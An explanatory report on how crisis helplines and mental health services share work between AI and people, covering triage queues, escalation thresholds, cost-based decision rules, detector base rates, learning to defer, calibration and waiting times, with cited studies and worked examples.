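# Human judgment and AI in crisis, abuse and mental health services: thresholds, handoffs and user control

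## Where AI and people share the work

Crisis services talk with people who are suicidal, abused or in acute distress by phone, text or web chat, usually for free. The US national service, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, is a network of more than 200 local call centers. It has received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats since the 988 number opened in July 2022, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. By March 2026, volume was 15 percent higher than a year earlier. In a 2025 survey, about three in four call centers reported staff shortages.

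According to the Social Science Research Council, the Trevor Project, which serves LGBTQ+ young people, and RAINN, which runs a sexual assault hotline, have worked with companies such as Google and Amazon to bring AI into their services. Police forces and child protection agencies use AI to score risk. More and more people bypass support services and talk to a chatbot such as ChatGPT about their problems.

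Most operators describe their use of AI as augmentation, in which the AI supports a professional who keeps the decision and the responsibility. The alternative is replacement, in which the AI does the professional's job. The safeguard is usually called "human in the loop", which in this report means that a person must review, approve or take over before an AI output takes effect. Many services use the phrase more loosely, and it matters a good deal exactly where in the process the person is involved.

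### Four arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, triage, AI ranks those seeking help by urgency and people handle the conversations. At Crisis Text Line, an American service whose trained volunteers answer by text, an algorithm "stack ranks" new texters by severity, its founder Nancy Lublin said in an interview on Tri States Public Radio (2020). Crisis Text Line's own account, *Detecting Crisis*, describes a texter who wrote one evening in December 2017 of having just taken an overdose of lithium. The algorithm moved the message to the top, a counselor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour, according to that account. Nobody approves the algorithm's ranking. A counselor can disregard the flag once the chat opens, but cannot undo the delay for someone the algorithm ranked too low. If every counselor is busy, even the texter at the top of the queue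 has to wait.

Under the second arrangement, the AI drafts messages and a counselor sends them. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied such a copilot on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. The counselor asks for a draft, which appears in a separate panel, and then edits, sends or discards it. A copilot may help the staff on duty handle more chats, but no messages go out when no counselor is on shift.

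AI can also score a case for a professional to decide. In 2017 the Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers then chose between custody and rehabilitation. Some child protection agencies use scores similarly. The professional may set the score aside, and the case should wait until a professional has decided. Durham's officers often followed the tool, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a machine has largely made and a person signs. The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

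In the fourth arrangement, the AI holds the conversation until a counselor takes over. Whakarongorau, New Zealand's national telehealth provider, built a "Welcome" service for people who text its 1737 helpline or open the web chat of Women's Refuge, and planned to launch it in May 2026. The AI introduces itself as an AI, asks for contact details and the reason for getting in touch, and offers breathing exercises if the person agrees (McBeth, *Whakarongorau builds AI-powered Welcome service*; Microsoft, *Whakarongorau Aotearoa / New Zealand Telehealth Services launches AI welcome service*). Microsoft supplied the technology, so its page is partly advertising. Anyone who prefers can wait in silence (Otago Daily Times, *AI tool to assist with telehealth mental health calls*). If no counselor arrives, the AI can only continue the conversation, because its design rules out clinical guidance.

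Every Welcome contact is meant to end with a person. Other systems carry on alone until a case reaches the escalation threshold, which is a level of estimated risk or a stated condition such as a mention of suicide. Escalation passes the case from an AI, or from a lower level of care, to a person with more authority or skill. The handoff that follows transfers the person seeking help and what the first helper knows about them. In a warm transfer, the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. In a cold referral, the person seeking help gets a number or a link and has to make contact alone. A chatbot with no staff behind it can offer only a cold referral, unless its maker has arranged a connection to another service.

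### Approval, monitoring and audit

People can check an AI's work before, during or after a conversation, and the timing determines what they can still prevent. With approval, a person checks each message before it takes effect. The Indian copilot's draft reaches nobody until a counselor presses send, so each message needs a counselor's attention. With monitoring, a supervisor watches many conversations and steps in when one goes wrong, but by then the client may have read the bad message. An audit reviews records afterwards, too late to help the client in the transcript, though it can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show.

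Monitoring is attractive because one person can oversee many conversations. In the *Complete Interview with Dena Trujillo*, Trujillo says that one clinician at Crisis Text Line oversees 20 volunteers, and that this works because the conversations are in text. But each of those 20 conversations already includes a trained volunteer. If AI replaced the volunteers, the clinician would be the only human helper across all 20, so the same ratio would provide much less protection.

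Scholars and officials have names for these positions. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a page that gives a European Union expert group's definitions, defines "in the loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it says is often neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" means the ability to intervene during design and monitor the running system. "In command" means the power to decide when and how to use the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "out of the loop", for systems that run without direct human input. A service that advertises human oversight could mean that a counselor reads every message, or that a committee reviews quality from time to time. Whakarongorau has promised elements of both, with professionals making all clinical decisions and a clinical governance committee overseeing the platform through ongoing quality checks.

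Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, the person overseeing such a system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, halt it, and stay alert to automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that classify emergency calls or set dispatch priorities. Adding a human does not take a system off that list, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, which describes the Commission's draft guidelines.

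### Misses and false alarms

When Crisis Text Line opened in 2013, it searched opening messages for 50 words, including "die" and "cut", that staff had picked mostly by instinct. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge". Auditors can describe such errors with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, so missing the bridge message lowers it. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a system leaves unflagged, so flagging the depressed texter lowers it. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which is what a counselor looking at a flag most needs to know.

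Published figures do not always distinguish sensitivity from accuracy. Crisis Text Line has said that a later model identifies 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk, which is its sensitivity. It has also claimed 90.2 percent "accuracy" for an earlier model, a figure that combines results for true cases and non-cases. Where few texters are in immediate danger, a system can be highly accurate and still miss many of those who are. Both figures are self-reported, and both models were trained on surveys that counselors filled in after the conversation, so a counselor's misreading can enter the training data as a true case.

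### Must a person always be involved?

Part of the argument for augmentation is that a person can answer for a mistake. Unlike software, a counselor or clinician can explain a decision to a family, an employer or a court, and can lose a license over it. This argument holds only if the person had real control, and the EDPS warns against using a human to deflect accountability for what a system decided.

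Human counselors can adapt to a caller's context. WashU's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (2026) describes interviews with 28 crisis line workers in Missouri about the performance measures that arrived with 988. Counselors sometimes stretched the recommended call length or adapted a safety plan because the standard one did not suit the caller. People who ask for a human want this kind of judgment, but it can also fail. Rae Waters Haight, who is autistic, once texted a crisis line whose counselor asked whether there was anything in his house that he could use to hurt himself. He took the question literally, went through the rooms in his head and answered yes, though he had no intention of using any of it. He went to bed, and the police came, he told the Los Angeles Times in *Autistic people are more likely to experience suicidal crisis*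 (2026). Sending police, an ambulance or another third party without the person's consent is an involuntary intervention, and in this case a human misunderstanding led to one.

Many clients want a person. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 conversations that human counselors at the same Indian helpline conducted without AI assistance. In 1,157 of them, the client suspected an AI. Of those clients, 250 said outright that they wanted a human, and two said they would rather have the AI. But 895 of the 1,157 gave no clear view either way, and the sample excludes people who would never contact a human service.

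Pham and colleagues use that finding to argue that keeping a human in the loop may be a lasting design requirement in crisis work. They did not test an AI-only service or measure client outcomes, so their argument rests on preference and trust.

But often no person is available. Lifeline in Australia promises crisis support only from real people, and its *Our promise* acknowledges that this is why there can be a wait. In Georgia, after the company running the state's crisis lines dropped the subcontractor that managed their staffing, 18 percent of callers were gone before anyone answered, against a state limit of 3 percent, as KFF Health News' *When Suicidal Calls Come In, Who Answers?* reports. The state later narrowed its definition of an abandoned call, which brought the rate down. In England, more than half a million people whom doctors and others referred for NHS talking therapies in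 2025 never reached the top of the waiting list, according to Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026). In such places, requiring a person to approve every AI output adds work for staff who already cannot answer everyone.

Some people will not speak to a person even when one is available. Fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, according to Wise (2026) in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* Samaritans lists stigma, cost and language among the barriers that a chatbot removes. A bad experience with a helpline can also discourage people. A New Zealander named Maia told Consumer NZ that she rang one helpline wanting someone to talk to and got an ambulance and the police. When she tried another, 1737, it was too busy.

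In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, specialists in medicine, psychology and law discuss whether a human must always be in the loop. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman argues that one always must, because an AI cannot give an unbiased evaluation of its own workings and no study of real outcomes has yet shown that AI is safe and effective in mental health care. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, reports strong results but still thinks a human is needed for now. The trial can count against Kleinman's second point, but it doesn't show how such a chatbot performs unsupervised, because people monitored the conversations throughout.

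Hank Greely, a law professor, says "it depends" whether AI needs a human in the loop. He would put the burden of proof on those who promote AI, and if they can show that it does as well without a human, he would not require one in its direct use. He allows that a human might sometimes make things worse. Pham and colleagues note that human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone in some studies, and better than either the human or the AI alone in others. The psychologist Robert Levenson wants the rate of terrible outcomes under AI compared with the rate under human therapists. Few therapists have anyone check their work once training ends, and he wonders whether clients will one day want an AI in the loop with every therapist.

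Greely and Levenson have the better test, but it should also compare AI with no help at all. For the caller who hung up in Georgia, the alternative to an AI was no conversation, so a comparison with a good therapist leaves that caller out. An unmonitored chatbot may still be worse than silence if it answers a suicidal person badly, and the discussion offers no figures to settle this. In the same American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, the sociologist Sherry Turkle rejects the framing. She argues that talk of humans in the loop assumes that AI belongs in therapy, when the question is whether it is an appropriate therapist in the first place.

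Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would set the amount of human supervision task by task. He would let an AI book appointments and give standard advice on sleep with little supervision, but wants substantial oversight for a definitive diagnosis. In every case, he says, an AI must have clear protocols for when to seek help, just as a medical student must.

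## How an escalation threshold is set

A protocol for when an AI should seek help needs a signal that someone may be in danger and a rule for how strong that signal must be before anyone acts on it. The rule is harder to set, because a threshold that is too high leads the service to miss people in danger, while one that is too low leads staff to spend their time on people who are safe. Police may also be sent to some of those people's homes.

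### From signal to action

The simplest signal is a particular word. Crisis Text Line originally used a list of 50 words, and anyone who knew the list could see which word had triggered a flag. But a keyword rule has no threshold to adjust, so a service that gets too many false alarms can only delete words, and each deletion may also cause it to miss real cases.

A classifier learns from labeled examples to give each message or call a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the service chooses the score at which it acts. A service can also ask a large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, to judge a conversation as a whole. The model can consider more context, but it may answer only yes or no, which leaves the cutoff hidden inside it. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, trained several such models on transcripts from Lebanon's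 national suicide prevention helpline. Each model answered in one word, so nobody chose the threshold. The researchers counted any output that was neither yes nor no as a no. That is acceptable in a research test, but in a live service it would leave a suicidal caller unflagged whenever the output was garbled.

A service can also assess suicide risk by asking the person directly. Operators on the Lebanese line use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose five items on suicidal thoughts range in severity from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent to act. Ma and colleagues classed a call as "at-risk" if either of the two mildest items was present, and as "high risk" if any of the other three was. A direct answer is better evidence than a guess from tone, though people can refuse to answer or play down their danger. Ma and colleagues cite a review that found no such questionnaire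 accurate enough to use alone.

A system can also combine a model's judgment with structured questions. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, built a chatbot in which one model holds the conversation, a supervisor model checks for signs of risk, and an assessor model runs a structured assessment when the supervisor finds any. In simulated conversations, the chatbot completed the full assessment most of the time. Answering questions is a small burden, so a system like this can start asking them on weak evidence.

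Danger can also build up over messages that look harmless individually. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes part of OpenAI's remedy, "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. The company built those tests from difficult cases and did not publish a false alarm rate with the results.

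The false alarm rate matters because false alarms accumulate as a person sends more messages. Suppose a detector correctly passes 99 percent of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages then has a 63 percent chance of setting it off at least once. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold chosen for single messages is still too low when the detector checks a month of messages.

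A signal can lead to very different actions, some of them barely visible to the user. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was beginning to move conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it says applies safety guidelines more consistently. For possible violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag a conversation and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

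### The cost rule

Suppose a system estimates that a person is in danger with probability p. Call the cost of escalating someone who is not in danger C_FP (for "false positive"), and the cost of failing to escalate someone who is C_FN (for "false negative"). If the service escalates, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

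(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The service should act at a probability of 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad, and at 50 percent if the two are equally bad.

C_FN is easy to misread as the cost of a death. It is really the harm that this particular action would have prevented, so an action that helps little has a small C_FN even when the danger is grave. Both costs therefore change with the action, and so does the threshold. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative, in units of the annoyance caused by one needless banner:

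| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline banner | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Human review | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Police visit | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |

A user who doesn't need a banner scrolls past it. A needless review takes staff time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. A needless police visit, like the one to Rae Waters Haight, can frighten or injure someone and discourage them from ever contacting a helpline again.

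These numbers are open to dispute, but only a large change in them would alter the order of the thresholds. For the police threshold to fall to the 2 percent that justifies a review, a police visit would have to do about 33 times as much good as the table assumes. Because the three thresholds differ, a service that uses a single threshold for all three actions will have the wrong one for at least two of them.

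Review also gives the decision about whether to involve the police a much better estimate of risk than the software's first guess. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may find that the user was quoting a song, or that the user plans to act tonight. This is a good reason to have a person check an automated flag before any drastic action, whatever one thinks of human judgment in general.

The rule leaves out the effect of one case on another. When there are many flags, everyone waits longer, so each false alarm does more harm as the number of false alarms rises. The threshold also depends on who weighs the harms. A company that fears a lawsuit over a death will give a lot of weight to a missed case, while much of the harm from a needless police visit falls on the user. I expect such a company to set its police threshold too low unless something forces it to count the harm to the user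 as well.

### What rarity does to a good detector

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 11.9 percent of the 11,335 people flagged would be true cases. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 945 hours per million users per week. A service with 100 million weekly users would need nearly 2,400 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

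Raising specificity to 99.9 percent cuts the false flags to about 1,000, raises the positive predictive value to about 57 percent, and brings review time to about 196 hours. Raising sensitivity to 100 percent instead, with specificity still at 99 percent, would lift the positive predictive value only to about 13 percent. When true cases are this rare, nearly all the reviewers' time depends on how often the detector flags people who are fine.

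The sensitivity, specificity and review time in this example are assumptions, and OpenAI has published none of them for its own system. The prevalence is an estimate that OpenAI says may change materially as its methods improve. The positive predictive value would be 6.3 percent if the true prevalence were half the estimate and 21.3 percent if it were double. The estimate also depends on some kind of detection, which has its own errors. A detector with 99 percent specificity would flag 10,000 people per million even if nobody had mentioned suicide, more than six times the number OpenAI reports. A system that measures something this rare must be far more specific, or its operator must correct for the false flags.

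The share of flags that are correct also depends on the unit being screened. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, if the same assumed detector screened each message, only 4.3 percent of its flags would be correct.

Under the illustrative costs above, a positive predictive value of 11.9 percent is high enough to justify a human review but far too low to justify a police visit. That figure is an average over everyone flagged, though, and the cost rule applies to each person individually. People just above the threshold have a lower probability than those far above it, so a service could have an acceptable average and still review thousands of cases that aren't worth a reviewer's time.

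In the helpline calls that Ma and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, operators recorded 30 percent as high risk. At that rate, about 97 percent of the same assumed detector's flags would be correct. A detector's advertised performance on helpline calls therefore gives very little indication of how it would do in a general chatbot.

### Sending a case to whoever is likelier to be right

Software can refer a case to a person when it is too uncertain to decide whether to act. The engineer C. K. Chow set out the mathematics of this "reject option" in 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a referral carries a penalty of d, the classifier should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. When the penalty for a referral is a tenth of the penalty for an error, that threshold is 90 percent. For a yes-or-no question about danger, people then decide every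 case in which the estimated probability of danger is between 10 and 90 percent.

Crisis services would move both ends of that band. Missing a real case is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so the lower end should be close to zero. A service that never wants software to act alone can remove the upper end, so that even a near-certain case goes to a person before anything drastic happens.

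Chow's rule depends on how unsure the software is and ignores how good the person is. A message full of slang may baffle the software and a middle-aged counselor alike, and then the referral buys nothing. Learning to defer corrects this by estimating the person's errors too. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the standard set-up: the software may choose any of the ordinary labels or an extra one that means "defer". Deferring costs a weight α if the expert turns out to be wrong, plus a fixed fee β for consulting them. If an error by the software costs 1, it should defer when

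α × P(the expert is wrong) + β < P(the software is wrong)

Suppose the software is wrong about 20 percent of a certain type of message, the fee is 0.1 and α is 1. If a counselor is wrong about 5 percent of those messages, the expected loss from deferring is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the software, so the counselor should get them. If the counselor is wrong about 15 percent, the expected loss from deferring is 0.25, so the software should keep them. The counselor is still more accurate, but the fee is larger than the difference in error rates.

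David Madras and colleagues compared learning to defer with the reject option in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). At each rate of deferral, the model that had learned to defer was more accurate, because it had adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. The best such models also outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to use samples of the expert's past decisions to train a classifier and a "rejector" that decides when to hand over. Their training objective is "consistent", meaning that with enough data it leads to the best possible rule.

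The guarantee depends on assumptions about the expert that fit a crisis line badly. The formal set-up assumes that the expert always gives the same answer to the same case, but a volunteer's answers can change by the end of a night shift. The penalty for each handoff is also fixed, although taking up a counselor's time does more harm when other people are waiting. Past decisions may be a poor guide to how counselors will decide once the software keeps the easy cases, because counselors then see only hard ones and know it. The title of *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) indicates that some researchers have begun to drop the assumption of a fixed expert.

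Learning to defer also requires data on when the expert was wrong, which crisis services rarely have. The labels at Crisis Text Line came from counselors' own surveys, and those in the Lebanese study came from operators. If the counselor's rating is treated as the truth, the counselor is always counted as right. The software will then defer whenever its own chance of error exceeds the penalty for deferring, and it can't learn which cases counselors misjudge.

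Even with perfect labels, the method would assign some cases to the software because the software was more likely than a person to be right. A service that has promised callers a human decision could not follow the method in those cases.

### Predicting suicide and detecting what someone has said

The best-studied task in this area is using medical records to predict who will attempt suicide or die by it. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), by Belsher and colleagues, reviewed 64 such models covering more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, but for death by suicide, most had a positive predictive value of 1 percent or less.

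Machine learning has not improved these predictions much. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Positive predictive values ranged from 6 to 17 percent. In the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the algorithms rated more than half of those who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk. The algorithms were no better than the paper questionnaires they were meant to replace. Carter, Milner and colleagues had found a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5 percent for suicide with those questionnaires, in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*.

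Some studies report much better results because of how researchers chose their samples. One Turkish study in the review reported a positive predictive value of 83.5 percent, but 45 percent of its sample had attempted suicide. About 2 percent of patients leaving hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year. In that group, the same test would have a positive predictive value of about 11 percent. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

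Drawing on evidence of this type, the English guideline body NICE tells professionals in *Self-harm* (2022, NG225) not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. They should not sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes either. Professionals should instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and work out a "risk formulation" by exploring the person's history, current circumstances, upcoming events and sources of strength with them.

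A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, although critics have argued otherwise, as Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019) recount in *Suicide prediction models*. Under the cost rule, its usefulness depends on the response that a high score triggers. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that the top 5 percent of risk scores at mental health visits accounted for 43 percent of later suicide attempts and 48 percent of suicide deaths. Only 5.4 percent of the patients in that group attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26 percent died by suicide. Those rates are far too low to justify detaining someone, but they are a good reason to phone. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of 17 percent, if specificity was 95 percent. Cognitive behavioral therapy,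 which costs more, needed a sensitivity of 36 percent.

Spittal and colleagues are unpersuaded, because a threshold that high leaves most future cases without the treatment. They would offer effective aftercare to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. I find that convincing where there is enough aftercare for everyone. Where there isn't, services will ration it by some other method, and the model should be compared with that method. Some models also appear to be better than average. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) identified five with good predictive performance on new data, although it also found too many models that nobody had validated.

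Detecting that someone is saying now that they want to die is a different task from prediction, so none of this settles whether software can do it. The evidence is in the conversation, a counselor can check it by asking, and such statements are common among people who call a helpline. In its guideline, NICE rejects prediction but expects emergency department staff to establish as soon as possible whether there is "immediate concern about the person's safety".

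The results for this task are more encouraging, though the evidence is still limited. Ma and colleagues tested their models on 60 calls, of which 18 were high risk. The main model for the original Arabic found 12 of the 18, and the main model for an English translation found 16. Their published scores imply three false alarms in Arabic and six in English. The models were worse at distinguishing the milder "at-risk" calls. The sample included only calls of five to ten minutes, and a difference of four calls is too small to rank the two models.

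Detection is limited partly because people often disclose risk indirectly, as Vowels and colleagues point out. In their tests of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now several generations old, suicidality was harder to judge than partner violence or substance misuse. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* notes that analysing what teenagers type cannot detect suicide risk in those who write nothing about it. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes a risk classifier for Reddit posts, lists quotation, sarcasm, fiction and discussion of somebody else as sources of false alarms.

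A stated intention also doesn't reliably predict what will happen next. A helpline that uses the detector to bring a counselor sooner is responding to what the caller has said, but if it turns a caller away because of a low score, it is making a prediction, and NICE's objection applies in full. The two uses can be hard to separate in a busy queue, where a caller ranked low may give up before anyone answers.

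### Calibration and unequal errors

The cost rule requires well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that among all the cases a system scores at 2 percent, about 2 in 100 turn out to be true. Many studies instead report how well a system ranks cases, usually as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. The English model that Ma and colleagues tested reached 92.6 percent on this measure for high-risk calls. But a system could rank every call perfectly and still overstate every probability tenfold. A service that applied a 2 percent threshold to its scores would then send reviewers cases with a real probability as low as 0.2 percent. None of the measures in the Lebanese study tests calibration.

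*Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* describes a test of a system that made 115,905 predictions at an American medical center in 2019 and 2020. The researchers compared the predicted probabilities with what happened, then recalibrated the model by adjusting its scores to fit the observed rates. A crisis service would need to repeat both steps whenever its callers or its software changed.

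Poor calibration can also affect only one group. Suppose a system's scores are accurate for most callers but are half the true probability for speakers of one dialect. With a review threshold of 2 percent, those speakers would have to reach a real risk of 4 percent before anyone reviewed their calls. The service would appear to treat everyone alike, but the effect would be the same as treating a missed case in this group as about half as serious.

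Recent studies give little idea of how often this happens. The Lebanese comparison suggests that translating Arabic calls into English need not lose much, but it used a different main model for each language, so it cannot isolate the effect of language. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* tested a model on 100 cases from a German crisis text line, all involving girls and young women. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to male callers or other languages. They call in particular for future tests with LGBTQ+ youth, who attempt suicide at two to three times the rate of their peers.

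*HALF* (2025) sets out a more direct test, which strips a post of clues to the writer's identity and then produces 18 versions that differ only in stated gender, ethnicity and age group. If the risk prediction changes between versions, the demographic label must have caused it. This can catch a model whose predictions change with the words "elderly man", but it would miss one that misjudges risk in the way elderly men actually talk about suicide. To detect that second fault, a service needs real conversations and some knowledge of who wrote them. The Reddit classifier in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* could not be audited this way because the data held no protected attributes, and anonymous helplines have the same problem unless they ask callers to volunteer their age, gender and language.

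## Triage queues and the wait for a person

When a triage model moves one person up the queue, other people wait longer. The added wait depends on how many people the model flags and how busy the counselors are.

### Code orange

Crisis Text Line marks urgent conversations "code orange", highlighting them in orange and moving them to the top of its queue. The status is meant for texters at imminent risk, who are thinking of suicide and have a specific plan, the means to carry it out, and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. More of these texters write between midnight and 4 a.m. than at any other time of day.

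The model that replaced the original list of 50 words, which Crisis Text Line described in July 2017, compared the opening messages of conversations that counselors had rated high-risk in their surveys with those of the rest. For each word or short phrase, it calculated a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(phrase and code orange) / (P(phrase) × P(code orange)) ]

If a phrase has no connection with risk, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Suppose a tenth of all conversations are code orange, but half of the conversations containing a certain phrase are. The fraction is then 0.5/0.1, or 5, and the phrase counts as evidence of danger. With this method, the model identified a texter the word list had missed, who had swallowed a bottle of ibuprofen. It also stopped flagging people grieving for a friend who had died by suicide.

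On a test set of more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52 percent fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13 percent lower miss rate. Crisis Text Line did not publish the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many people in danger the model still missed.

A later version combined several neural networks, which Crisis Text Line trained on all conversations that counselors had tagged "Suicide", a broader label than imminent risk. This model also used only the opening messages, so it could not account for a plan that a texter disclosed halfway through the conversation. Crisis Text Line said it was now "positioned" to serve 94 percent of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

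*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports, citing Crisis Text Line, that the median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3. The 75th percentile fell from 35 minutes to 11, so a quarter of these texters still waited at least 11 minutes. This can't be the same group of texters if 94 percent got an answer within five minutes. The two claims must refer to different periods or different definitions of high risk, unless the 94 percent was a target. All of these figures are Crisis Text Line's own, and those in its two posts date from about 2017 and 2018.

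Crisis Text Line still uses AI to move messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top of its queue. In the first issue of Interconnected, it says that texters reach a volunteer "within minutes". Newer models also predict when a texter is about to drop out, so that a supervisor can step in. The article gives no accuracy or waiting figures for any of these models. It says that about a quarter of conversations involve suicidal thoughts, so the priority group would be large if the triage model flagged them all.

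### What a priority queue does to everyone else

Queueing theory gives the cost of a large priority group. Take a line with one counselor, who is busy 90 percent of the time. Contacts arrive at random, and conversations vary in length around an average of s (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). Flagged contacts go ahead of unflagged ones but never interrupt a conversation. Write ρ for the load, here 0.9, and f for the share of contacts that the model flags. The average waits are then:

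- first come, first served: s × ρ / (1 − ρ)
- flagged contacts: s × ρ / (1 − fρ)
- everyone else: s × ρ / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

| Share flagged | Flagged contacts wait | Everyone else waits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0s | 9.0s |
| 10% | 1.0s | 9.9s | 9.0s |
| 25% | 1.2s | 11.6s | 9.0s |
| 50% | 1.6s | 16.4s | 9.0s |

If conversations average 20 minutes, everyone waits about three hours without triage. Flagging a tenth of contacts cuts their wait to about 20 minutes and adds 18 minutes to everyone else's, which seems very worthwhile. Flagging half leaves the other half waiting nearly five and a half hours.

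The last column never changes, because triage redistributes waiting and adds no staff.

A person in danger whom the model misses is worse off than with no triage, because flagged contacts go ahead of them. Suppose a model flags 10 percent of contacts and catches 86 percent of the people in danger. People in danger then wait 2.2s on average, including those the model misses. A model that flags half of all contacts would have to catch 96 percent of the people in danger to achieve the same average. Lowering the threshold to catch more people in danger can therefore lengthen their average wait.

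Real helplines have many counselors, which makes waits much shorter at the same load, although under these assumptions the ratios between the waits stay the same. The example also assumes that urgent conversations are no longer than others and that nobody hangs up. If urgent conversations are longer, putting them first raises the average wait. On a real line, some unflagged callers will give up, which shortens the queue for those who remain. A manager who looks only at the average wait of answered calls could mistake this for an improvement.

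Adding capacity or reducing demand has a much larger effect on the average wait. If one contact in nine went elsewhere, the load would fall to 80 percent and the average wait would fall from 9s to 4s. If contacts rose by about 6 percent, the load would reach 95 percent and the average wait would rise to 19s.

### Crisis Message Detector 1

Triage works best when urgent messages are rare and someone has time to handle them. Both were true at Cerebral, an American online mental health care company. Its patients message their care teams by chat, mostly about things like appointments and medication, but some also do so in a crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues, a team that included Cerebral staff, built Crisis Message Detector 1 to find messages that suggest suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury.

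Every ten minutes, a script collects the new messages. A filter removes those that contain none of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then estimates the probability that each remaining message signals a crisis. Messages above 1 percent go to a channel on the workplace messaging app Slack, where a crisis specialist reads them and marks each flag as appropriate or inappropriate. The threshold reflects the view of clinicians, managers and data scientists that one missed crisis was as bad as 20 false alarms.

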